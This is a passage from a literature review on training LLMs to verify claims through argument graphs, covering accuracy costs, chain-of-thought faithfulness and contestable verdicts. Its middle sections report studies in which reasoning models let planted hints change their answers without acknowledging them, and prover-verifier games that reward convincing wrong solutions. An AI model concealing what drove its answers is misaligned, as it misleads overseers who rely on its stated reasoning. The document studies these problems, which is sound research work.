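*Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that GRPO gave the best results at the largest sizes but was less stable and needed more tuning at smaller ones. ITA's direct GRPO model had no such tuning. Freedman and colleagues lacked the resources for a broad search over learning rates and other settings for any of their models, and they note that their results may underestimate ITA for that reason. The results may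 also underestimate the direct models for the same reason.

Both methods were also tested on different kinds of claims from those used in training. The True and False training claims are about common misconceptions, while the test claims require several steps of inference or come from professional fact-checkers. An organisation with a few thousand labelled claims from its own work would train on those, and direct training might then gain much more accuracy.

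*OpenFC* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that searches for evidence and then names the verdict. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims of a kind included in its training data, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 72.2 to 88.0 for supported claims and from 59.1 to 81.6 for refuted ones. Scores on AVeriTeC rose for all four verdicts. Search accounts for part of the difference from ITA's direct GRPO model, so these gains aren't an estimate of what training on labels alone would achieve.

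The argument-based method was also at a disadvantage. Its scorers made fewer passes through their data than the direct models did, and its neutral starting score excluded the model's direct answer. A trained system that included that answer might beat everything in the table, but its verdicts would then depend partly on a number with no stated reason.

These results come from small models working without retrieved evidence. The best balanced accuracy on AVeriTeC is 48.5 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing, so none of the systems has stored much information about these claims. Stronger models may lose more accuracy when they reason through arguments, as they did in the 2024 ArgLLM study, which used models without further training. But stronger models would also write better arguments, and nobody has yet trained a large enough model both to argue and to predict labels directly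 to test whether the loss is greater.

### Recognising Uncertain claims by their source

The Uncertain claims in TFU come from different sources than the other claims, so a model may score well by recognising the kind of sentence. The details of those sources make this shortcut look easy.

The training claims labeled "Uncertain" come from a dataset that Freedman and Toni (2025) built for another purpose in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*. They asked GPT-4o for claims with a given probability of being true, from 10 to 90 percent in steps of ten, and kept 517 of the 800 it wrote. One claim is about whether left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Like the test claim about robotics and product quality, it describes a general tendency, and a model could learn to answer "Uncertain" to any claim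 of that form.

Another problem with these labels is that a claim GPT-4o wrote to be 90 percent likely counts as Uncertain, and ITA trains its scorer to give it 0.5. If the claims are spread evenly over the nine levels, two thirds of them fall outside the band between 1/3 and 2/3 that ITA uses for Uncertain. Both routes learn from these labels, so the problem favours neither, but it limits what either can learn about uncertainty.

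The Uncertain test claims come from DEBATunE, which *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?* (2024) introduced to train models to argue for either side of controversial topics. The claims are therefore labelled Uncertain because people disagree about the topics, without anyone having to weigh the evidence. This may favour methods that use arguments, since popular debate topics have plenty of arguments on both sides, and a graph with several arguments on each side usually ends up Uncertain. Even the baseline that only counts arguments gets 55.5 percent on TFU with Qwen3-8B.

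True and False training claims have their own surface cues. The claims derive from TruthfulQA, which Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) checked for such cues in *Judging by the Cover*. The researchers gave a simple classifier six features of each answer, such as its length and the number of negations, but not the question. The classifier distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Without the negation count, its accuracy was 62.5 percent.

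The likely reason is that TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, so the right answer is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a smaller relative of ITA's model, learned to pick the right answer 83 percent of the time from the answer choices alone. Turning the answers into standalone claims may have removed some of these cues. If it didn't, a model trained on the claims could learn that denials tend to be true, which would help little on other datasets. SFT is the most exposed to this problem, but ITA could also be affected because its scorer reads the claim too.

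Similar problems appear elsewhere in fact-checking research. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) examines shortcuts that arise from how researchers construct the "not enough information" class. It cites earlier findings that on FEVER, a widely used dataset, models that read only the claim were competitive with models that also read the evidence. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news collection, cites work in which detectors based on writing style performed much worse once a text's source no longer revealed its label.

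AVeriTeC is the better test here because all three of its labels come from the same fact-checking organisations. BSM-G beats the untrained direct model by 4.2 points on TFU but by only 0.6 on AVeriTeC. We would expect this if the scorer had partly learned to recognise debate topics, but other explanations are possible. SFT could have learned to do the same, yet it gained only 2.4 points on TFU. Accuracy on TFU's True and False claims alone would help show whether the scorer was recognising debate topics.

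### Later work

No later study seems to have trained both routes on the same claims. In their November 2026 comparison, Han and colleagues use newer and much larger models but train neither route. For future work, they suggest using the formula's results to revise how a system constructs and scores its arguments. ITA already does this during training, but they didn't test it.

The closest parallel uses tables and images rather than language. In *Deep Arguing*, Gould and Toni (2026) trained argument-based classifiers and ordinary neural networks on the same labelled data. As in their earlier system, each training example is an argument for its own label. Neural networks now set both the arguments' base scores and the strength of the links between them, and a new image attacks the examples that are irrelevant to it.

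Gould and Toni report accuracy competitive with the ordinary networks on data that include CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They also replaced the formula with one that adds weighted strengths instead of multiplying many factors. They say this gives stronger gradients, and it would avoid the saturation that weakens ITA's training signal. However, their arguments are existing examples, so the system never has to express its knowledge in sentences.

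## Whether the cost comes from writing reasons or from the formula

Without GPT-5's help, the trained argument models were roughly four or five points less accurate than the direct ones. Writing reasons may itself make a model classify worse, or the drop in accuracy may come from computing the label from a few scores instead of letting the model choose it. Research outside formal argumentation helps to separate these explanations. Models that reason in free text write reasons but use no formula, while concept bottleneck models compute the label from a few readable scores but write no arguments.

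### Prompted reasoning outside mathematics

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answers from 110 papers. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, up to 95 percent of the gain from reasoning came from cases where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

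Models did even better on symbolic problems when they wrote only a plan and a separate program carried it out. This benefit may not extend to argument graphs, even though a formula also does the last step there. The program works because everyone agrees on the rules of arithmetic, but there is no similar agreement on how much one argument about a claim outweighs another.

Newer studies of classification also find small gains, and sometimes losses. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested ten models on five datasets, including ones on news topics, sentiment and sarcasm. Chain-of-thought typically improved the larger models' results by 1 to 3 percent. Methods that arrange the reasoning steps in a tree or graph often did no better than a direct prompt, while using many times the computation. *LAMUS* (2026) found that on legal texts, only models with at least eight billion parameters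 consistently benefited from reasoning. Fine-tuning brought the largest gain, 9.27 percent.

The results from medicine are worse. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, compared the two kinds of prompt on 87 tasks built from health records, case reports and online consultations. Of 95 models, 82 did worse when they reasoned first. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, weaker models generally lost more, and the 13 models that improved gained at most 2.2 points. Some of the tasks involve extracting or summarising information, so the scores don't measure classification alone.

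The loss grew with the length of the reasoning. GPT-4o lost about 5 percent of its direct score where the reasoning was shortest and about 15 percent where it was longest. The loss was smaller where the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the source text. These are only correlations, but they would make sense if models drift from the facts as they write. Models have less room to drift when each argument is one sentence long.

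Writing a case for each side, as argument pipelines do, doesn't seem to reduce accuracy either. In *Multi-Agent Dialectical Refinement for Enhanced Argument Classification*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) had models debate whether a passage in a student essay was the main claim, another claim or a premise. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the debates and reached an F1 score of 85.7, averaged over the three classes, compared with 84.9 when it had the same definitions but no debate. An earlier model fine-tuned on labelled essays had scored 89.5, so training on labels helped more than the debate did. The judge also read the essay itself, so it could ignore a bad debate, which a formula can't do.

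### Fine-tuning with and without reasons

Prompting studies can't show how much accuracy a model loses by reasoning after it has been trained on labels. The cleanest comparison of trained models comes from content moderation. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one dataset in several ways. One version learned to output only the labels, and others learned to write reasoning first. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote the reasoning for the training examples after seeing the correct labels.

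The table gives F1 scores, in percent, on ordinary safety benchmarks and on custom policies, where the model must apply rules that may differ from those in its training data.

| Trained on | Answers in the test | Safety benchmarks | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Directly | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Full reasoning | After reasoning | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| One-sentence reasoning | After one sentence | 84.1 | 85.4 |
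| Half with reasoning, half without | Directly | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Half with reasoning, half without | After reasoning | 84.6 | 86.8 |

Reasoning did not reduce accuracy here, even when it was a single sentence. The gain of 0.9 points on the safety benchmarks is small, though larger than the usual variation between repeated answers from one model (under 0.5 points).

The model trained on a mixture did as well on the safety benchmarks when it answered directly as when it reasoned, so that gain evidently came from learning from DeepSeek-R1's reasons during training, not from writing its own during the test. GPT-5's arguments may have helped the ITA scorer in the same way. On custom policies, writing reasons during the test still added 1.3 points, perhaps because unfamiliar rules require more reasoning.

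*GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning on reasoning worked better than fine-tuning without it for moderating text and images together, in models with three and seven billion parameters.

Results from reinforcement learning are less favourable. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, to detect hateful memes either by naming the label directly or by explaining first. These are the F1 scores on three datasets for the yes-or-no question of whether a meme is hateful.

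| Model and training | HatefulMemes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, direct, SFT | 71.9 | 77.9 | 74.3 |
| 3B, explains first, GRPO | 63.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| 3B, explains first, ExPO-HM | 74.7 | 80.7 | 75.6 |
| 7B, direct, SFT | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| 7B, explains first, GRPO | 74.5 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| 7B, explains first, ExPO-HM | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |

With ordinary GRPO, the models that explained first did worse in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 8.5 points. Mei and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which depends only on whether the final label was right and so gives little guidance on the explanation. The writer in ITA, with its two samples per claim, has a similar problem.

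ExPO-HM, the paper's own method, reversed the result. It first trains the model on a moderation manual with detailed labels, such as the kind of attack and the group attacked. Reinforcement learning then starts with those labels and adds the yes-or-no question later. An extra reward encourages explanations that leave the model confident and correct, and penalises confident errors. On HatefulMemes, adding these steps in turn raised the 7B model's score from 74.5 to 75.8, 78.4 and 81.1.

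The explanations do not account for all of that gain, because the direct model had neither the manual nor the detailed labels for this question. A more elaborate direct system that also retrieves similar examples scored 80.2, 81.0 and 77.8, about a point below ExPO-HM. The experiment does show that the loss under ordinary GRPO came from the training and that better training could remove it.

Some apparent losses in accuracy from reasoning are formatting failures. In *GRADE* (2026), a fine-tuned model that classified tutoring dialogues had its score on one measure fall from 0.72 to 0.22 when its reasoning mode was on. The model left the reasoning empty and wrote out mathematical solutions instead of labels. Training on augmented data brought the score back to 0.72.

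Evidence from models trained for fact-checking is incomplete. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B to search for evidence, reason and then label a claim. On FEVEROUS, a set of claims to check against text and tables, the untrained model labelled 49.6 percent correctly. Fine-tuning on reasoning written by GPT-4o lowered this to 47.4 percent, while reinforcement learning with live searches raised it to 61.2 percent. The paper suggests that fine-tuning taught the model to imitate the form of the reasoning. No version was trained on labels alone, so the results don't show whether reasoning beats direct prediction.

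Average accuracy can also hide a loss from reasoning. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, studied detectors of unsafe text and of unsupported answers, and found that reasoning usually raised overall accuracy. But when they set the threshold so that a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B flagged at most 1 percent of safe texts, it caught 40.0 percent of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8 percent with it. Reasoning had pushed the model's confidence towards 0 or 1, even when it was wrong. In one case, a zero-shot model's probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9 to 99 percent as it reasoned.

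A fact-checking service that can only rarely call a true claim false would have the same problem. It is hard to predict whether argument graphs have it too, because saturation pulls final strengths towards 0.5 while the scorer's training pushes them towards the extremes. The ITA study reports accuracy at the usual cut-offs, which isn't enough to tell whether they do.

### Why reasons add no information but can still help

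Suppose a model reads a claim X, has knowledge K stored in its weights, and writes arguments Z. The correct label is Y. Once X and K are fixed, the only other influence on Z is the random choice of words, which has nothing to do with Y. Write I(Y; Z) for the mutual information between Y and Z, which measures how much reading Z reduces uncertainty about the label. Then:

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X, K)

Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. It means that the best possible judge who reads only the arguments can't be more accurate than the best possible judge who reads the claim and can use everything the model knows. Arguments can leave knowledge out, and they can't add any. (Retrieved documents can, and so can training on a stronger model's text, because that changes K.)

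The inequality assumes judges with unlimited computing power, but a real model does only a limited amount of work before it outputs a word. For example, a model judging the claim that Ada Lovelace could have met Mozart may have stored that Lovelace was born in 1815 and that Mozart died in 1791. It can still give the wrong one-word answer, because it has to recall both dates and compare them at once. Writing the dates down first adds no new information, but it makes the stored knowledge easier to use because the model then only has to compare the two dates.

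In free-form reasoning, the model still has the claim as input when it picks the label. Guo and colleagues sketch the process as x → z → y, from text to reasoning to label, but in their full equation the label depends on both x and z. The model therefore doesn't have to discard information, so any loss of accuracy must come from distraction or poor training. An argument graph is more restrictive because the formula receives only the scores.

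Even so, DF-QuAD can reproduce a scorer's own belief exactly. Suppose the scorer believes that a claim is true with probability p, and the graph has one argument on each side. If the scorer gives the supporter a score of p and the attacker 1 − p, then d = 2p − 1, and the claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5(2p − 1) = p. The formula by itself therefore doesn't reduce accuracy when both sides have an argument.

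The loss in accuracy comes from requiring each score to reflect the quality of one argument, which leaves out anything the model knows but did not write down. A scorer that sets the scores to p and 1 − p doesn't meet this requirement, because it ignores what the arguments say. The formula adds a hard limit only when one side has no arguments. If the writer gives no attacking argument, a claim that starts at 0.5 can't end below 0.5, so no choice of scores can make the verdict False.

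### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model scores a set of features with human-readable names, then computes the label from those scores alone, usually as a weighted sum. For example, a restaurant review might score 0.9 for good food and 0.6 for slow service. If the weights are +2 and −1.5, the total is 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9, and the model predicts a positive review because the total is above zero. These models don't write reasons, so they can be used to test how much accuracy is lost just by predicting the label from readable features.

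*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) compared concept bottleneck models with ordinary fine-tuned classifiers built on the same pretrained models, RoBERTa-base and GPT-2. The bottleneck versions were 1 to 5 percent less accurate. After an automatic step that corrects the concept scores, they roughly matched the ordinary classifiers and beat them on some datasets. The models are small and old and the tasks are fairly easy, but both sides of the comparison were trained, which is rare in the argument literature.

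Two competing designs, which used GPT models to label the concepts, did significantly worse. ITA's best scorer likewise did much better than scores obtained by prompting in the same graph. In both cases, accuracy depended heavily on how well a model had learned to fill in the readable layer, and simply having that layer explains little of the loss.

Concept bottlenecks have an advantage over DF-QuAD because they learn a separate weight for each concept. If slow service matters little, training can shrink its weight. DF-QuAD has no weights to learn, so the scorer has to make every adjustment through the scores. But many concept models depend on an explicit list of concepts, as *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) points out, while an argument writer can raise a point that nobody anticipated.

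Some bottlenecks use free text instead of a list, which makes them more like arguments. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a classifier sees only a written caption of an image. On six benchmarks, it was competitive in accuracy with other concept models, though some that use stronger image models scored higher on several datasets. Unlike an image, which a caption can't fully describe, a claim is short enough to repeat in full.

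Accuracy alone doesn't prove that a model bases its predictions on the named concepts, because the concept scores can carry hidden information about the label. *Chat-CBM* (2025) describes a case in which standard models classified accurately but correcting their concepts by hand was ineffective, and attributes this to such leakage.

### The accuracy cost of checkable answers

A separate line of research trains models to give answers that a weaker system can check. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced a game in which an untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with limited abilities. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to grade-school mathematics using GPT-4-family models. A small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. In one role, the prover was rewarded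 for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the other, for wrong solutions that did.

Training a model only to get the right answer gave the highest accuracy but made its solutions hard to follow. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on. Training with the game kept solutions as easy to check as the starting model's. The resulting model was more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

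Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the 2024 accuracy figures as about 60 percent with the game and 80 percent without it. This 20-point loss is far larger than the loss in the trained argument comparison. Kim and Lee suspected the loss arose because one model had to both find the answer and make it checkable, so they split the work. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solution in a checkable form while keeping the answer.

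| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

With the translator, the model solved about one fewer of the 1,024 test problems. Kim and Lee avoided nearly all of the accuracy loss, but they did not test whether people found the translator's solutions easier to check, so they did not show that the method keeps the whole benefit. They also note that the prover in the ordinary game had to write its proof without reasoning first, which may explain part of its poor result.

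If a direct model chose the label and a second model wrote arguments to match, accuracy would not suffer, but the arguments would no longer determine the verdict, which would defeat the purpose of an argument graph. In a milder split, the model that writes the arguments could reason freely first, and the formula would still determine the verdict. Kirchner and colleagues similarly suggest separating a model's reasoning from its proof.

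A more capable writer may help less than its accuracy suggests. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, 2026) gave weaker models unfinished reasoning from 12 reasoning models and measured how often the weaker models could complete the task. The best-performing models' reasoning was among the least useful to them. A small scorer might have similar trouble with a strong model's arguments, although a one-sentence argument has to be more self-contained than a fragment of long reasoning.

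### What carries over to argument graphs

The moderation results make it unlikely that short written reasons reduce accuracy by themselves. They are weaker evidence about ITA's arguments, because its scorer reads each argument alone, whereas in free-form reasoning a later step can use an earlier one. If one argument gives the year Lovelace was born and another gives the year Mozart died, no later step compares them, so the scorer has to supply the missing date from memory for each. A writer can avoid this by putting both dates in one sentence, but on claims that take several steps, such as those in StrategyClaim, some of the usual benefit of reasoning may disappear.

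The meme experiments carry over more directly, since they involve the same difficulty of teaching a model to write good reasons from labels alone. ITA could use the same remedy and train its writer on more detailed feedback, such as whether each argument is factually correct. The 20-point drop in accuracy from mathematics is a poor guide to claim verification, because those models had to write whole solutions that a verifier would accept, while an argument writer only has to write a few sentences.

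The only evidence on the formula itself comes from untrained systems. Han and colleagues' formula beat a language model that read the same graph, but a model trained to read such graphs might do better.

A trained version of that test would separate the two sources of loss. Researchers could train a model to write arguments and then name the label itself, using the same claims and outside help as the other systems. Its accuracy gap with a model trained only on labels would measure the loss from writing arguments, and its gap with the argument graph would measure the loss from leaving the decision to scores and a formula. The ITA study has no such model, so we can't tell from its results how much of the loss comes from each.

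## What the argument graph lets people check and change

Losing a few points of accuracy is worthwhile only if people gain something from the graph. One certain but narrow gain is procedural faithfulness, which means that the verdict follows by calculation from what the reader can see. Anyone who has the arguments and links, the base scores (including the claim's own), the formula and the cut-offs can calculate the system's verdict. Freedman and colleagues compare this to a decision tree, whose rules fully explain its output because nothing else produces it.

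The guarantee covers the recorded graph, but not a new run of the system. In the ArgLLM experiments, the models sampled text with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7), so a second run on the same claim could produce different arguments and a different verdict.

It also fails on claims where something other than the graph determines the answer, such as ARGORA's override or ArgRAG's fallback to a direct answer.

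Some systems display an argument graph but don't use it to make decisions. In *Glassbox*, Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026) present a chat system that shows an argument map next to each answer, but a language model writes the answer. They say the map shows the model's stated reasoning, not its internal computation.

Their accuracy results still show what happens when an untrained model writes arguments but no formula picks the label. With support-and-attack maps, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.1 points below chain-of-thought on StrategyQA, the source of StrategyClaim, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 1.8 points below. On the other two benchmarks, the maps changed accuracy by −0.5 to +1.4 points.

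### Why chain-of-thought gives no such guarantee

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two paths by which information can travel from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one direct. When information takes the direct path, the reasoning may look sufficient and agree with the answer even though the model would have given the same answer without it. An argument graph has no direct path, because the formula that computes the verdict doesn't use the prompt. If a model sets the claim's starting score, that score is a direct answer, but the reader can see it and recompute the verdict without it.

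Researchers can test for the direct path by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was a particular option. Another was that the model had chosen that option in an earlier conversation. If the model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention that influence.

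Written hints changed a model's answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it. The rate was 53.9 percent for hints presented as a professor's opinion and 35.5 percent for hints presented as the model's own earlier answer.

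The exact rates depend on the method. A second classifier, which combined keyword matching with a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent. Young reports that an earlier study found a rate of 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own rate for that model was 74.8 percent, perhaps partly because the new hints were more explicit. By any of these measures, someone reading the reasoning would often miss what had changed the answer. People who see only the final response would miss it more often. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final responses did.

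A hint could also influence an argument pipeline by changing which arguments the model writes or how it scores them. But the hint could affect the verdict only through those arguments and scores, which the reader can see and dispute even without knowing that a hint influenced them.

Training on correct answers doesn't reliably fix chain-of-thought. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models with reinforcement learning on 40 puzzle-like tasks, rewarding only the final answer. They measured two properties of the reasoning:

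- Causal importance is how much the probability of the model's answer changes when the researchers cut the reasoning short. If it barely changes, the model had settled on the answer before it wrote the reasoning.
- Sufficiency is whether another model, GPT-4o mini, reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does from the reasoning and the question together.

In the main experiment, with Qwen2.5-3B, causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended low, meaning the written reasons had little influence on the answer, the model that answered directly was about five points more accurate on average than the one that reasoned. Where either measure had ended high, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate.

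They also found that, on eight of the worst tasks, fine-tuning on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised the final causal importance from about 0.05 to about 0.4. Adding a reward for either property also improved both without reducing accuracy. Training can therefore make free-text reasoning more faithful on average, but computing each verdict from its graph with a formula guarantees that the verdict follows from the graph.

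*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that chain-of-thought reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. But models probably don't need it for many claims, since Sprague and colleagues found in their survey that writing out the steps barely helps outside mathematics, logic and other symbolic tasks.

### Which way a correction moves the verdict

Freedman and colleagues prove that some corrections to an argument graph can move the result in only one direction, whereas users have no reliable way to correct a chain-of-thought answer.

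The proof applies to graphs in which each argument has a single path to the claim. An argument is "pro" if that path has an even number of attack links (including zero) and "con" if the number is odd. For example, a rebuttal to an attacker is pro because its path has two attack links.

Write τ(b) for the base score of argument b and σ(c) for the final strength of claim c, with a prime (′) for their values after a change. The first property, base score contestability, covers raising one score while everything else stays the same. If τ′(b) > τ(b), then:

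- σ′(c) ≥ σ(c) if b is pro
- σ′(c) ≤ σ(c) if b is con

Under the second property, argument relation contestability, the same two inequalities hold when a user adds a new argument b and links it to an existing one. Lowering a score or deleting an argument with nothing attached to it has the opposite effect.

The proof for DF-QuAD traces the effect of changing an argument's base score along the path. Raising the base score can't lower that argument's final strength. Each support link passes the change on in the same direction and each attack link reverses it, so an even number of attacks leaves the direction unchanged. Adding an argument is the same as raising its score from 0, because an argument with a score of 0 has no effect in the formula.

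Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with a true statement from StrategyClaim that the model Mixtral had labelled False. The attacking argument had a score of 0.9 but contained a fallacy. Lowering its score to 0.5 changed the verdict to True. If the claim started at a neutral 0.5 and had one supporter, this edit could change the verdict only if the supporter's score was above 0.5 and at most 0.9. Dejl and colleagues built ArgLLM-App to let users make such edits.

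The edit doesn't always change the verdict, because the properties guarantee the direction of its effect but not the size. Suppose a neutral claim has one supporter at 0.6 and two attackers at 0.9. The table shows what happens as a user disputes the attackers.

| Attackers' scores | Claim's strength | Two-way verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.305 | False |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.325 | False |
| 0.9 only (the other deleted) | 0.35 | False |
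| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.425 | False |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.545 | True |

Deleting one attacker isn't enough to make the verdict True here, because the other still outscores the supporter. A user who lowers both attackers equally has to bring each below about 0.37. A claim with a lower starting score is harder to turn True. If a model starts the claim at 0.1, the supporters' combined force must exceed the attackers' by 0.44, so deleting every attacker doesn't change the verdict when the supporters' combined force is below 0.44.

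The inequalities include "or equal" because some edits change nothing. Under DF-QuAD, an attacker that scores exactly 1 brings the combined attack to its maximum, so editing the other attackers makes no difference. For quadratic energy, Freedman and colleagues state that the inequalities are strict whenever the claim's strength isn't 1. That result needs another exception, because a claim that starts at 0 stays at 0 as long as its attackers outweigh its supporters. Neither exception applies to the claim itself when it starts at 0.5.

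The properties also assume that the rest of the graph stays fixed. In an example from Nowak and colleagues, a researcher asks Glassbox whether to accept another request to review a paper. Raising one argument's confidence from 0.60 to 0.90 lifts the claim from 40 to 52 percent. When the researcher submits the edit, the language model rewrites the map and drops one of the attacking arguments, which lifts the claim to 63 percent. The formula accounts for only the first 12 points. The other 11 come from the model's rewrite, and no theorem guarantees the direction of that change.

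None of this depends on the user being right. Someone who mistakenly lowers the score of a sound argument gets an equally predictable result.

### Working back from a desired verdict

A user can also choose the result first and have an algorithm find the edits that produce it. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) presents such an algorithm for graphs whose links have weights from 0 to 1. A weight multiplies the strength that an argument passes along the link, so it expresses how relevant the argument is, while the base score expresses how credible it is. In one example, a film recommender rates a film at 0.827 when the user would give it 0.3.

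The first step is to work out which strengths a claim can have. In a graph with one layer of arguments, a claim is strongest when every support link has a weight of 1 and every attack link a weight of 0, and weakest when these weights are swapped. With the usual formulas, it can also have any strength in between. The claim in the earlier worked example (supporters at 0.8 and 0.5, attackers at 0.6 and 0.3) scores 0.59 under DF-QuAD when all the weights are 1, but changing the weights can give it any strength from 0.14 to 0.95.

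The algorithm increases each weight by a tiny amount in turn and records how much the claim's strength changes. It then adjusts all the weights in proportion to their effects, keeps them between 0 and 1, and repeats until the claim is within 0.01 of the target. Yin and colleagues tested it on 100 randomly generated graphs of each size, from 10 to 100 arguments, under three formulas including DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. The algorithm reached the target every time, in under 1.5 seconds on average. The targets were always halfway between the lowest and highest possible strengths, so the test shows that the search works, but not that people would find the new weights sensible.

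This approach suits film recommendations better than fact-checking. Users know how much they like a film, so weights that reproduce their rating may capture their taste. In fact-checking, someone who already knows the right strength for a claim doesn't need the system's verdict. Some choice of weights could produce any of the three labels in the example above, and the algorithm would find weights for a false label as easily as for the true one. When people have already confirmed that a verdict is wrong, the algorithm could still help by showing which links contributed most to it.

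### Corrections that carry over to other cases

ArgLLM builds a new graph for each claim, so after someone corrects one graph, the model can still make the same mistake on the next claim. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) address this in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* with ArgEval, which builds its graphs once and reuses them. They tested it on treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

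A language model, gpt-oss-20b, listed the treatments mentioned in relevant pages of four clinical guidelines, and the researchers kept nine. For each treatment, a model wrote arguments for and against it, scored them, and stated when each one applies. For example, one argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves brain areas with critical functions or the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, which rates how well a person can manage daily life.

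A model extracts the relevant facts from each patient's case description. Ordinary code removes the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet, and DF-QuAD computes a score for each treatment from those that remain. A change to a general graph therefore affects every later patient to whom the edited argument applies.

The test had 360 artificial cases, covering every combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test on the tumour, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. Sex was included as an irrelevant detail. A set of rules labelled each treatment for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, giving 3,240 labels. An oncologist helped write the rules and reviewed them.

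Dejl and colleagues compared ArgEval with a plain reasoning model and with an adapted ArgLLM that built new graphs for every patient. Both comparison systems had the relevant guideline passages. Label match is the share of scores in the right range for their label. NDCG measures how well the system ranks the treatments, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The last column shows how many tokens the models generated, in millions.

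| Method | Label match | NDCG | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, plain | 87.8% | 0.958 | 6.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, adapted ArgLLM (4 variants) | 84.3–86.8% | 0.963–0.974 | 19.9–22.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, ArgEval (8 variants) | 44.3–84.9% | 0.851–0.965 | 0.6–2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, plain | 86.3% | 0.953 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, adapted ArgLLM (4 variants) | 82.2–86.2% | 0.974–0.982 | 21.7–25.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, ArgEval (8 variants) | 62.8–88.2% | 0.896–0.978 | 0.6–1.7 |

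The best ArgEval variant matched more labels than either plain model, but only two of the 16 variants beat the plain version of the same model, and both used Qwen3-30B. Someone setting up the system for a new disease would have to choose a variant without knowing these results, and a bad choice could lower accuracy by more than 40 points.

Much of the variation comes from the treatment's starting score. Variants that started every treatment at 0.5 averaged 80.7 percent, while those in which a model set the score averaged 65.5 percent. In claim verification, by contrast, a model's starting score usually helped. There, the model scored the claim being verified. In ArgEval, it scores a treatment before seeing any patient, and a treatment that is good in general may be wrong for a particular person.

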